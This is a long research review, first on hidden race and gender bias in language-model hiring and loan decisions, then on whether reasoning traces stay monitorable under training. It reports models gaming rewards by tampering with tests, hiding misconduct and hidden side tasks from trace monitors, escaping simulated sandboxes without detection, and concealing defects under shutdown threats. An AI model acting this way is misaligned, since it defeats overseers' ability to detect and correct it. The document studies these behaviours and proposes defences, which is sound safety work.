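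The check for citations also counts a trace as not mentioning a group if the trace cites an activity associated with that group but does not name the group. Some of the 49 biases may therefore have involved proxies that the model mentioned in its trace.

### Realistic prompts and edited representations

Earlier studies had found that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to make models treat applicants equally. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found the same with simple prompts. They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these additions, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates,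 even though the prompts still told the models not to discriminate.

Asking for reasons sometimes changed the decisions. When the prompt included details about Meta, three leading commercial models favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, but it returned when the prompt also asked for the top 10%.

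Karvonen and Marks used keywords and a second model to search the written reasons for mentions of race or gender in the settings where decisions were biased, and found none. They also examined Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often. The decision on 63 résumés flipped with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and none of the reasoning traces acknowledged either. Traces are least likely to be complete in tasks like this one, where a model doesn't need to write out steps to decide and can easily find respectable reasons for either decision.

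They then tried to remove the bias by editing the model's activations, the lists of numbers with which it represents text internally. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people. The difference between the two averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u along which the model distinguishes the groups. If v is the activation at some point in the text and b is the midpoint between the groups along u, the edit replaces v with

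v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and v·u measures how far v lies along it. If texts about Black candidates average 3 on this measure and texts about white candidates average 1, the edit sets the value to 2 for every candidate and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In four open-weight models, which anyone can download, the edit cut gaps of up to 11 points to below 2.5, and usually below 1. The models' scores on a standard test of general knowledge fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points.

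Karvonen and Marks also tested the edit on a proxy for race. They removed candidates' names and added membership of a college alumni group. The models favoured candidates linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. Removing the race direction greatly reduced this effect. The researchers had found that direction in a separate dataset that did not involve these colleges, so the result is good evidence that the models used the college as a proxy for race and not only for other things, such as prestige. Like averaging sex out of insurance prices, this remedy requires data on the trait being removed.

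The researchers looked for omissions in the reasons commercial models gave, but they edited open-weight models because the edit requires access to activations. They therefore did not show both results in the same model.

### Names, languages and descriptions

If models respond to names, an employer could delete them. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested this with 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format, twelve pairs of male and female names, and five models. Female names raised the overall score by 0.16 on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore names and gender lowered this only to 0.14, not a significant change. Deleting the name removed almost all of the difference, but that result was guaranteed because the two versions were then identical. Real applications from men and women would still differ in other ways.

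Language models can infer a candidate's ethnicity and gender from a résumé without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) took 100 nameless résumés and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with men and women of four ethnic groups in Singapore. They then asked the models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender. Every model they tested scored above 0.9 on both, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 is perfect. Languages alone revealed ethnicity, while hobbies and activities revealed gender. When the 18 models in the study assessed candidates, they tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men.

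Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical details, such as baking for women and building computers for men, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. Asking the models for a short explanation before the verdict did not consistently make them fairer and sometimes widened the disparities. This finding and the mixed results of Karvonen and Marks suggest that employers can't rely on asking models for reasons to reduce bias.

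Men also came out ahead when Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Each model played both an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert, and in all ten cases the male versions received higher estimates on average, by about 1% to 3%. The male and female versions had the same work history but different descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. The researchers separated the two influences in four of the models:

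| Change | Raised the estimate, ordinary recruiter | Raised the estimate, senior expert |
|---|---|---|
| Male name, title and pronouns, same descriptions | 3 of 4 models | 1 of 4 models |
| Descriptions typical of men | 4 of 4 models | 4 of 4 models |

The descriptions may have acted as proxies for gender, or "technical lead" may suggest a better-paid job. The models' written recommendations also described women as warmer and less assertive, but most of this wording came from the applications.

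In six small open-weight models that Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested, competitive language in the job advertisement also lowered women's scores, though the candidate's stated gender was the main cause of the differences. The favoured group varies with the model, the details and the task, so an employer can't correct for bias by assuming that every model favours the same group.

### Whether training caused the silence

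These experiments show that permitted details can influence a model, but not that their influence grew when developers trained it to avoid racism and sexism. Such training, often called alignment, typically rewards answers that human raters prefer. There are at least three explanations for why a trait can influence a model without appearing in its reasons. The model may never have put the influence into words, training may have removed the words, or training may have moved the influence from the trait to other cues. Only the last is a shift into proxies. Each makes a different prediction about what would change during training:

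| Explanation | Effect of the trait when stated openly | Effect of its correlates | How often the reasons cite the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in words | No change needed | No change needed | Low from the start |
| Training removed the words | Stays | No change needed | Falls |
| Training moved the influence | Falls | Rises | May fall |

In an early study of this problem, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that language models trained on human feedback expressed less overt racism but remained prejudiced against speakers of African American English. Keita and colleagues note that the dialect led models to suggest less prestigious jobs, for example. Dialect can act as a proxy for race even if applicants never state their race. But the prejudice's survival after training is not evidence that training strengthened it. The training examples may have covered only open statements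 about race and left reactions to dialect unchanged.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, came closer to testing the third explanation by comparing Llama 3 before and after alignment. When they asked the model whether it agreed with stereotypes, such as a link between "black" and revolvers, agreement fell from 49.6% before alignment to 8.1% afterwards. When they asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with pleasant or unpleasant ones, it matched "black" with the unpleasant words 64.1% of the time before alignment and 91.4% afterwards. An unbiased model would do so about half the time.

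The researchers argue that alignment made the model less likely to represent race internally when the context was ambiguous, so its safeguards against stereotypes did not switch on. When they inserted activations that clearly concerned race into a smaller aligned version, the share fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The rise may have little to do with prejudice against people, even though it looks like influence moving to a less obvious cue. The aligned model may be treating "black" as a colour and matching it with a revolver because revolvers are often black. The share was almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt made clear that the words meant colours, but only 38.5% when the researchers used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead. The experiment is the best comparison of a model before and after alignment, but it tested word associations rather than decisions about applicants.

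Making race more prominent reduced bias in the word test, but removing it reduced bias in hiring, which complicates the choice of remedy. Both results can be right if recognising race activates a safeguard against stereotypes but also lets the model use race when choosing between applicants.

Refusals can hide preferences too. *Silenced Biases* (Himelstein, LeVi et al., 2025) points out that many tests count a refusal to answer a question about social groups as a fair response. The study examined ten models and found preferences between groups beneath the refusals in every model family. This fits the second explanation, in which training changes what a model will write more than what it prefers. But the models had to choose between whole groups, such as nationalities, with no information about individuals, and a preference in that setting may not affect how a model treats two applicants with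 detailed résumés. The study also focused on models that developers had already aligned, so it does not show what the preferences were like before alignment.

Arcuschin and colleagues more directly compared two models trained from the same base. One had ordinary training on example answers, and the other, QwQ-32B, was trained with rewards for correct reasoning. Each had three unverbalised biases in the loan task, and in both models the check for citations removed about 97% of the factors with significant effects. Training a model to reason therefore changed which biases appeared but not how many. The researchers did not test the base model itself, so alignment could still have caused both models to leave these biases unstated. They suggest that alignment may have overcorrected in favour of women and minorities, but say they have no direct evidence.

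Models also leave out factors that no one would train them to avoid, which is a good reason to think that some influences were never in words. Developers have little reason to discourage a model from mentioning formal language, yet Gemma 3 27B cited it in only 2.4% of cases. The model almost never mentioned fluent English in loan decisions, but cited it in 79% of responses in a hiring test. Whether it mentions a factor seems to depend more on the task than on any taboo.

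Race is harder to explain this way, because some models do mention it. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race in 67.5% of ordinary university applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes listed an applicant's likely minority status as a point in favour. Other developers may have trained their models not to make such remarks, or Grok's training may have encouraged them. The comparison doesn't show which, because the two models differ in many other ways.

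Models can infer ethnicity from a list of languages, and editing their representation of race changes their decisions, so a missing representation can't explain why they don't mention race. The evidence doesn't yet show whether training removed mentions of race and sex from their stated reasons or the mentions were never there. The third explanation has even less support, since none of these studies found that a protected trait lost influence over decisions about applicants while its correlates gained it.

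A developer could test all three by saving copies of a model throughout training. Each copy would judge pairs of applications that differ in a stated trait, and other pairs that differ only in a correlate such as college or dialect. The developer would also have to separate training that rewards acceptable decisions from training that penalises the content of the model's written reasons, because only the second kind depends on someone reading the reasons.

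## Reasoning traces of language models under training pressure

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader reads the traces and penalizes forbidden reasoning, the trace is under much the same pressure as a lawyer's explanation for striking a juror. Experiments on reward hacking can test the effect of this pressure more directly than the studies of job and loan applicants could, because researchers can change what the grader reads and often know whether the model cheated.

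### How a penalty changes a trace

An attempt consists of a trace c followed by an output o, such as an answer or a repaired program. Let R be how far the attempt's score lies above or below the average. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, training moves the model's weights in the direction

R × [∇ log P(c) + ∇ log P(o given c)]

The first term in the brackets is the change in weights that would make the trace more likely, and the second is the change that would make the output more likely after that trace. The score multiplies both. Training therefore changes the trace even if the score depends only on the output, and it favours traces that tend to precede good scores, whether or not they describe how the model reached its output.

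Suppose a model has to repair a program. Honest repairs pass the tests 30% of the time, and tampering with the tests produces a pass 90% of the time. A pass scores 1, and a monitor deducts 1 whenever a trace describes tampering.

| Attempt | Average score, no penalty | Average score, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest repair | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Tampering that the trace describes | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Tampering that the trace does not describe | 0.9 | 0.9 |

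The penalty gives open tampering the lowest reward, as the developer intended, but tampering without mentioning it in the trace still gets the highest. Whether training changes what the model does or only what it writes depends on whether the model can tamper silently in this way. If tampering takes so much planning that the model has to write the plan down, honest repair becomes the option with the highest reward. Training also can't reinforce something the model never tries, so silent tampering has to occur occasionally before it can become more common.

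OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising a model's reasoning traces made the reasoning look clean but did not stop the misconduct. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Jacob Drori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this work.

Google DeepMind has since published a comparison that comes close to isolating the effect of inspection, in the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model (quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng 2026). The company re-examined a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the traces had been open to grading. The share of reward hacks that happened silently rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in the traces. In a comparable run with the traces hidden from grading, mentions of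 hacking stayed roughly constant.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while hacks acknowledged in the trace fell by only about a tenth. So a monitor could still have caught nearly two-thirds of the hacks at the end. This is better evidence about inspection than the juror, admissions or insurance studies, because the second run removed inspection and kept the training similar. But it is only one pair of runs, and the passage doesn't give the second run's rate of silent hacking.

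### Grading only the output

As a precaution, OpenAI proposed keeping monitors away from the trace during training and grading only the final output. Drori and colleagues found that training this way can still change the trace, in two ways. The same weights produce the trace and the output, so a model that learns to write innocent-looking outputs may start to write innocent-looking traces too. The trace also affects the output that follows it, so penalizing the output can also penalize the trace that led to it.

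Training can favour one reasoning trace over another even when no grader reads either. Suppose two traces both lead to a correct answer worth 1 point, and an output loses 0.5 points if it mentions the file that contained the answer. In the first trace, the model states that it read the answer from the file, and 80% of the outputs that follow mention the file. In the second, the model doesn't state this, and only 10% of the outputs that follow mention the file. The average score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 for the first trace and 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95 for the second, so training favours the second.

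Drori and colleagues tested this on three tasks with small open-weight models, averaging ten runs of each. In every task, they penalised the output for containing something the model would normally write in its trace.

| Task | Penalised in the output | What happened to the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a puzzle and submit the answer to a checking script | Mentions of the script, or of reading its code | Fewer mentions of reading the answer from the script |
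| Factorise the derivative of a polynomial | The derivative written out in full | The written-out derivative disappeared |
| Answer a question accompanied by a hint | Mentions of the hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint |

In the first and third tasks, the researchers chose the correct answers at random, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the script or using the hint. It kept succeeding after its trace stopped describing this, which shows that it was still doing it. In the polynomial task, however, the target behaviour was writing out the derivative, so a model that no longer writes it out has stopped the behaviour. When a reader pointed this out, the researchers agreed that the task did not show obfuscation. The penalty had changed how the model reasoned, perhaps towards the other factorising method in the examples it had seen.

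They also tried two remedies. One uses separate models to write the trace and the output, so habits can't spread between them. The other excludes the output penalty from the part of the update that concerns the trace, so both traces in the file example would earn 1. Together, the remedies fully restored the missing mentions in the puzzle task and recovered most of the written-out derivatives, with little or no loss of reward. They also preserved the mentions in the hint task, but the model's training reward fell almost to zero.

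An earlier research note had reported the effect only in the puzzle task. A commenter objected that the cheating was easy and probably needed little reasoning, that a single task might have taught the model a narrow trick, and that the penalty on the output was close to a penalty on the thoughts themselves. The commenter added that the task was impossible to do honestly, so the model had to cheat to get any reward, and that the effect was modest. In one version, a judge's average score for forbidden content in the traces fell from about 0.32 to 0.13, while the model's pass rate fell by 11%. One of the researchers replied that training four times as long had lowered the judge's score to 0.05 with a pass rate of 87%, higher than in the shorter runs. The researcher also said the team had not tried many set-ups to find the effect.

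The later paper answers the objection about a single task, and the longer run weakens the objection about size. The objection that the tasks require cheating is harder to dismiss. That design lets researchers prove that the misconduct continued, but it also means honest work scores roughly zero, so a penalty could never have made honesty the better option. The experiments therefore show that output penalties can hide misconduct, but not how often the same penalties would have stopped it in a task where honest work also earns reward.

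### Solving problems without a trace

Traces can also become less informative when nothing is penalised, partly because models are getting better at solving problems without writing out any steps.

Researchers usually measure how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning by the time a person would need for the hardest problems they can solve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used 43 benchmarks and found that leading models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes. This time had doubled roughly every year since 2019.

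The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported a much larger jump on 2 December 2026. Its figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. At one doubling a year, that increase would have taken about 2.7 years, although AISI and Redwood used different problems. AISI had warned in its pre-release assessment of Astra that the estimate might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

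OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, traces this ability partly to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Perplexity measures how well it predicts:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gave that piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a trace. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of a strong correlation between the two. Developers also aim for lower perplexity in pretraining because it makes models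 more capable generally, so they can't easily give it up to keep traces readable.

According to OpenAI's study, some architectural changes have a similar effect. GPT-6 Astra makes limited use of one called recurrent depth, which runs the model's calculations through some of the same layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text, so more of the computation can happen between words. OpenAI says this has done little damage to monitoring so far.

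Neither cause requires anyone to read a trace, and neither did refitting in insurance. But here the model's reasoning becomes harder to read, while what it relies on stays the same.

### Controlling what the trace contains

The other ability is trace control, or controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about the content or form of its trace. A model without this control can't make its trace look acceptable to a monitor, even if it has an incentive to.

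OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid a certain word. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. They often wrote in the trace that they were failing to comply, but kept failing. Telling them that a monitor was watching raised compliance only slightly. Larger models complied somewhat more often, but compliance fell when models reasoned for longer, and in one small open-weight model it fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that models' control over their traces was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but warned that nobody understood why it was so low or knew whether it would stay low.

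It did not stay low for long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, compares three of its models on traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, or roughly 550 to 950 words. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on the card, quotes the results:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

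The change across the industry may be less sudden than these figures suggest, since some of the apparent rapid loss may result from testing more models. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger trace control than any model current in October, but that nobody knew this when it came out because OpenAI's test did not yet exist.

OpenAI's November study also found that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can increase trace control. In the March finding, reinforcement learning steeply reduced it. Both results may be correct, because the March result came from one seven-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, and the reinforcement learning behind a flagship model covers far more kinds of task. But the March result can no longer support the hope that more reinforcement learning will keep traces faithful.

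AISI likewise found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of a trace when told to, but the recent models still had difficulty keeping it out when the trace ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, tested whether a model's ability to shape its trace on request affects what the trace reveals the rest of the time. They trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on its own solutions to 15,000 mathematics problems, with the reasoning rewritten in the voices of different characters. The examples contained no misconduct or monitors. The model became better at following many other instructions about its trace.

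The researchers then gave it an ordinary task together with a hidden side task and asked a monitor to find signs of the side task in the trace. They scored monitorability as

(share of completed side tasks that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent traces that it clears)

Without instructions to hide anything, the original model scored 0.94 on average and the retrained one 0.68. When told to hide the side task, the retrained model scored 0.22. The researchers had set the monitor to flag about 5% of innocent traces, and at that setting the three scores correspond to catching roughly 99%, 72% and 23% of the side tasks.

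Shorter traces explained part of the difference in some tests, but the gap remained among traces of similar length. In the examples the researchers read, the retrained model had done the side task but left it out of the trace. The researchers gave a second open-weight model, Kimi-K2.6, the same kind of training and tested it on longer, multi-step tasks. In an email-filtering task, it carried out the hidden task while discussing only the assigned one in its reasoning.

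Side tasks that required written reasoning remained much easier to catch. On physics side tasks, the retrained model's monitorability score was 0.16 below the original's when it could solve the task without a reasoning trace, but only 0.07 below when it could not. Written instructions to be open about hidden tasks restored much of the lost monitorability.

### Whether monitoring caused the decline

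Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also reported declines in their latest models. The decline came after monitors became common, so it may be a response to monitoring, though the timing alone doesn't establish this.

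Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from many laboratories, had already called the opportunity to monitor traces fragile. As Yong and colleagues summarise their argument, a trace can reveal misconduct either because the model has to write the reasoning down or because it tends to write it down anyway. If n is the share of misconduct that requires written reasoning, and d is the share of the rest that the model discloses without needing to, then

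share of misconduct visible in traces = n + (1 − n) × d

This assumes that a monitor understands whatever the model writes. Some invented figures show how the two parts combine:

| | Requires writing (n) | Disclosed anyway (d) | Visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| Better at working without a trace | 20% | 90% | 92% |
| Less inclined to disclose | 50% | 40% | 70% |
| Both changes | 20% | 40% | 52% |

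Better pretraining lowers n, which by itself does little harm to monitoring as long as the model still discloses its reasoning. Penalizing traces lowers d. But the experiment by Yong and colleagues lowered d without any penalty, so evidence that a model has begun to disclose less doesn't establish that monitoring was the cause, and the last column alone provides even less information.

OpenAI attributes Astra's decline to greater capability and says that it put no direct pressure on the traces. *Astra is hard to monitor* gives several reasons to doubt that capability is the whole cause. The decline was larger than earlier trends would predict, and it was concentrated in tests where candid reasoning could count against the model, such as those involving destructive actions or health questions. Pretraining data may also now include many descriptions of laboratories monitoring traces, which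 would let inspection influence a model indirectly. The concentration suggests that the model is sensitive to having its reasoning read, but the results also depended on whether a task required written reasoning, which may explain some of the pattern.

OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded traces while training several released models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would degrade traces. These accidents suggest that a small amount of grading has little effect, but they don't show how much is needed to degrade traces. The Google DeepMind run shows that ordinary training can reach that level.

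AISI's sandbox test suggests that trace penalties are not a general explanation for how models evade monitoring. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their traces. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. A penalty on the wording of traces can't easily account for the increase over earlier models, because the monitor never read the traces. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

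Inspection does affect traces while a model is in use. OpenAI compared Astra's traces with and without telling it that a monitor was reading them. When told, Astra wrote shorter traces, and it shortened them disproportionately when it was doing something wrong. OpenAI found no successful evasion in tasks that Astra couldn't do without a trace, and monitors that saw actions as well as traces still worked reliably. Researchers can't always make such a clean comparison, however, because a model may suspect it is being tested without being told. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated.

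### Omitted reasons and substitute reasons

When an insurer deletes sex from its pricing model, an auditor with the right data can measure how much weight moved onto the fixed list of remaining inputs. A language model's reasoning trace, however, is separate text that can change while the decision logic stays the same. The model may omit a reason, as some models did with race in loan decisions, or give a pretext. Neither is a proxy, because a proxy would require training to change what the model relies on.

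The experiments on training pressure mostly show models omitting disallowed behaviour from their traces. Yong and colleagues found side tasks missing from the trace, and Google DeepMind measured hacks that the trace did not mention. Drori and colleagues also observed pretexts, in which the model claimed in its trace to have used one method when it had clearly used another. In the polynomial task, the model may have replaced the penalised method with a permitted one, but this was a real change in what it did, and the new method carried no information about anything forbidden.

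None of these experiments shows a model shifting its reliance to a correlated substitute. The main ones could hardly have done so, because Drori and colleagues randomised the answers so that only the script or the hint would predict them. In the omitted-variable formula, b + cd, this sets d to zero, because no permitted factor correlates with the disallowed one. To look for a proxy, researchers would have to supply one, such as a permitted clue that agrees with the hint in 80% of the training questions. After penalising mentions of the hint, they could make the two disagree and see which one the answers follow.

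There is reason to expect models in such a test to omit the disallowed factor from their traces rather than replace it. In the program repair example, a model that stops describing its tampering keeps the full 0.9, while one that relied on a permitted clue that was right only 80% of the time would score less. As long as a factor remains available, penalizing mentions of it gives a model no incentive to switch to an inferior replacement. Insurers had to find replacements because they could no longer legally use the factor itself. The closest equivalent for a language model would be for a developer to remove the hint or lock the test files, then check what the model relies on instead.

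## Training and audit methods meant to prevent concealment

Penalizing a model for misconduct that a monitor detects can teach it to hide the misconduct rather than stop. Developers can avoid this by keeping monitors out of training, but then nothing in training discourages the misconduct or keeps the model's reasoning traces informative. Three papers from 2026 propose other ways to use oversight.

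### Rewarding traces that predict the output

Ordinary training shapes a trace to help produce a good answer, so the trace may leave out details a monitor needs. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, therefore add a separate round of training that rewards traces for being informative about the output. They try to raise conditional mutual information, which measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already knows the prompt.

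To estimate it, they have the model write n traces for the same prompt x, each followed by an output. If trace zᵢ precedes output oᵢ, its score is

score = (1 / length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ given x, zᵢ) − log(average of p(oᵢ given x, zₖ) over all n traces)]

The score is high if the output is much more probable after its own trace than after a typical trace for that prompt. Suppose the model writes four traces, and one output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.3, so the score before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.3), or about 0.98. If the trace had been vague enough to precede any output, the output would have been equally probable after all four traces, and the score would have been zero.

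This calculation uses only the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to label misconduct or decide what a monitor should look for. The model also gets no feedback from a particular monitor that it could learn to evade. Training treats all scores above the 75th percentile as equal, so the model can't succeed by improving only the traces that were already clear.

A model could raise its score dishonestly by giving its traces private meanings that predict its outputs but that no reader would understand. To discourage this, Anwar and colleagues limit how far the link between traces and outputs can move from where it started:

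D[p_new(o given x, z), p_old(o given x, z)] ≤ ε

Here D is the χ² divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, and ε is the amount of change the researchers allow. Each trace must still lead to roughly the same outputs as before, so its meaning can't drift far. This discourages a private code but does not rule one out. Limiting only the overall mix of outputs would not prevent such drift, because the model could keep the same mix while changing which traces came before which outputs.

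The researchers tested the method on a seven-billion-parameter model they had deliberately trained to conceal cheating. The model wrote short programs and earned reward for passing the tests it could see and for getting past a monitor that read its traces. Hidden tests then showed which programs really solved the problem.

| Model | Programs that cheat | Honest solutions | Share of cheating the monitor catches | False alarms | Average trace length (tokens) |
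|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to conceal | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 53 |
| Then rewarded for longer traces | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 233 |
| Then rewarded for informative traces | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 237 |
| The same, without the limit on change | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 359 |

The false alarm rate is the share of programs without cheating that the monitor flags. Longer traces alone barely improved the monitor's performance. The model cheated least without the limit, but more than two-thirds of its programs neither cheated nor solved the problem. About three in four of the monitor's alarms were also false in that setting.

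### Revealing misconduct or replacing it

A trace can become a better guide to the output in two ways, either of which can raise the score. In what Anwar and colleagues call revelation, the model behaves as before but its trace now shows what it is doing. In replacement, the model switches to a different kind of trace that leads to different behaviour.

In the programming test, the model cheated less and the monitor caught a larger share of the cheating. Undetected cheating fell from about 851 to about 167 of every 1,000 programs. It would still have fallen to about 262 if the monitor had kept catching only 1.4% of the cheating, so the drop in cheating accounts for most of the improvement. When the researchers had one version of the model write code from the other version's traces, they found that the gain in honest solutions came mainly from the new traces. The original model could already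 write correct code after a trace of that kind but seldom produced such traces itself.

The replacement behaviour tended to be honest here, but the score does not require honesty. A model that switched from one kind of cheating to another, and planned the new kind openly, could score just as well.

A second test used a customer-support model with 120 billion parameters. Training on synthetic documents had taught it to hide product defects, and further documents described a monitor and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning showed concealment. The further documents made its reasoning traces less revealing, even though no grader had penalised the traces. After the new training, the model denied a defect in 24.5% of the cases where one existed, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%.

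The method also helped some models that had not learned to conceal anything. In one test, a monitor read part of a smaller model's trace as it responded to harmful requests and predicted whether the answer would be unsafe. The monitor's accuracy, with safe and unsafe answers weighted equally, rose from 64% to 75%, even though the traces became shorter. In another test, the researchers first trained a model to reason briefly, as developers might to save money. The method then restored 56% of the monitorability lost in that training and kept 80% of the reduction in length, but a simple reward for longer traces did about as well.

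But a trace can predict an output well without revealing what a monitor needs to know. An earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, divides the information into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

O is the output, Z the trace, X the prompt, and Y the property of the output that matters, such as whether a program cheats. Training raises the total information the trace carries about the output, but only the information about Y helps the monitor. Suppose a program uses one of two equally likely methods and, independently, has an even chance of cheating. A trace that states only the method carries one bit of information about the output and none about whether the program cheats.

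The reply in the earlier paper is that if training only adds information about the output, no property becomes harder to detect and at least one becomes easier. Training may not meet that condition, so the main evidence is that monitors generally improved in the experiments. The improvement remained when Anwar and colleagues removed passages in which the model had copied its answer into the trace. Still, the monitor missed 63% of the remaining cheating in the programming test, and nobody yet knows whether the gains would last through further training or hold against a model trying to evade the monitor.

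The method also seems poorly suited to detecting hidden bias in lending and hiring, because a pretext can score as highly as the real reason. If a trace lists high debts as a concern and the model then rejects the applicant, the trace predicts the rejection very well, even if the applicant's religion made the difference.

### Confining what a model learns from cheating

OpenAI already tries not to train against its monitors. According to *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026), OpenAI keeps attempts flagged by its misalignment monitors in training and leaves their rewards unchanged, because it fears that removing the rewards would favour concealed misconduct. But rewarding a model for cheating teaches it to cheat. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the reward and discarding what the model learns from it.

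Their method, GRAFT, freezes the model's existing parameters and adds two sets of new ones, called "retain" and "forget". The model attempts its tasks with both sets switched on. A monitor then decides which of them learns from each attempt:

| Attempt | Update to the retain set | Update to the forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | Normal | Normal |
| Flagged as cheating | None | Doubled |

After training, the developer removes the forget set. The update for a flagged attempt is doubled because it changes only one set instead of two. With a normal update, the model would learn detected cheating more slowly than undetected cheating, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty. With the doubling, the monitor never affects the reward, so the model gains nothing by evading it. Fitting an insurance model with sex as an input and then averaging sex out follows the same logic.

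In one toy experiment, a very small model answered questions such as what colour a banana is and earned a bonus for using any of four filler words. The monitor recognised three of them, and when the model was penalised for detected words, it learned to use the fourth consistently. Ward and colleagues ran six toy experiments of this general kind. Models trained with GRAFT did not learn to avoid the monitor in any of them, and once the forget set was removed, they cheated less than models trained by any other method.

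The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles. The model could earn full reward by solving a puzzle or by cheating in one of three ways, only one of which the monitor recognised.

| Training | Attempts with any kind of cheating |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 4.7% |
| Penalty for detected cheating | about 26% |
| Two sets of parameters but no monitor | about 22% |
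| GRAFT, after removing the forget set | 1.6% |

With the penalty, the model never used the kind of cheating that the monitor recognised, so a developer who relied on the monitor might have thought the model was honest. But it used one of the other kinds in about 26% of attempts, up from 1.6% before training. After GRAFT, the model's solve rate on a version of the puzzles that made cheating impossible was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

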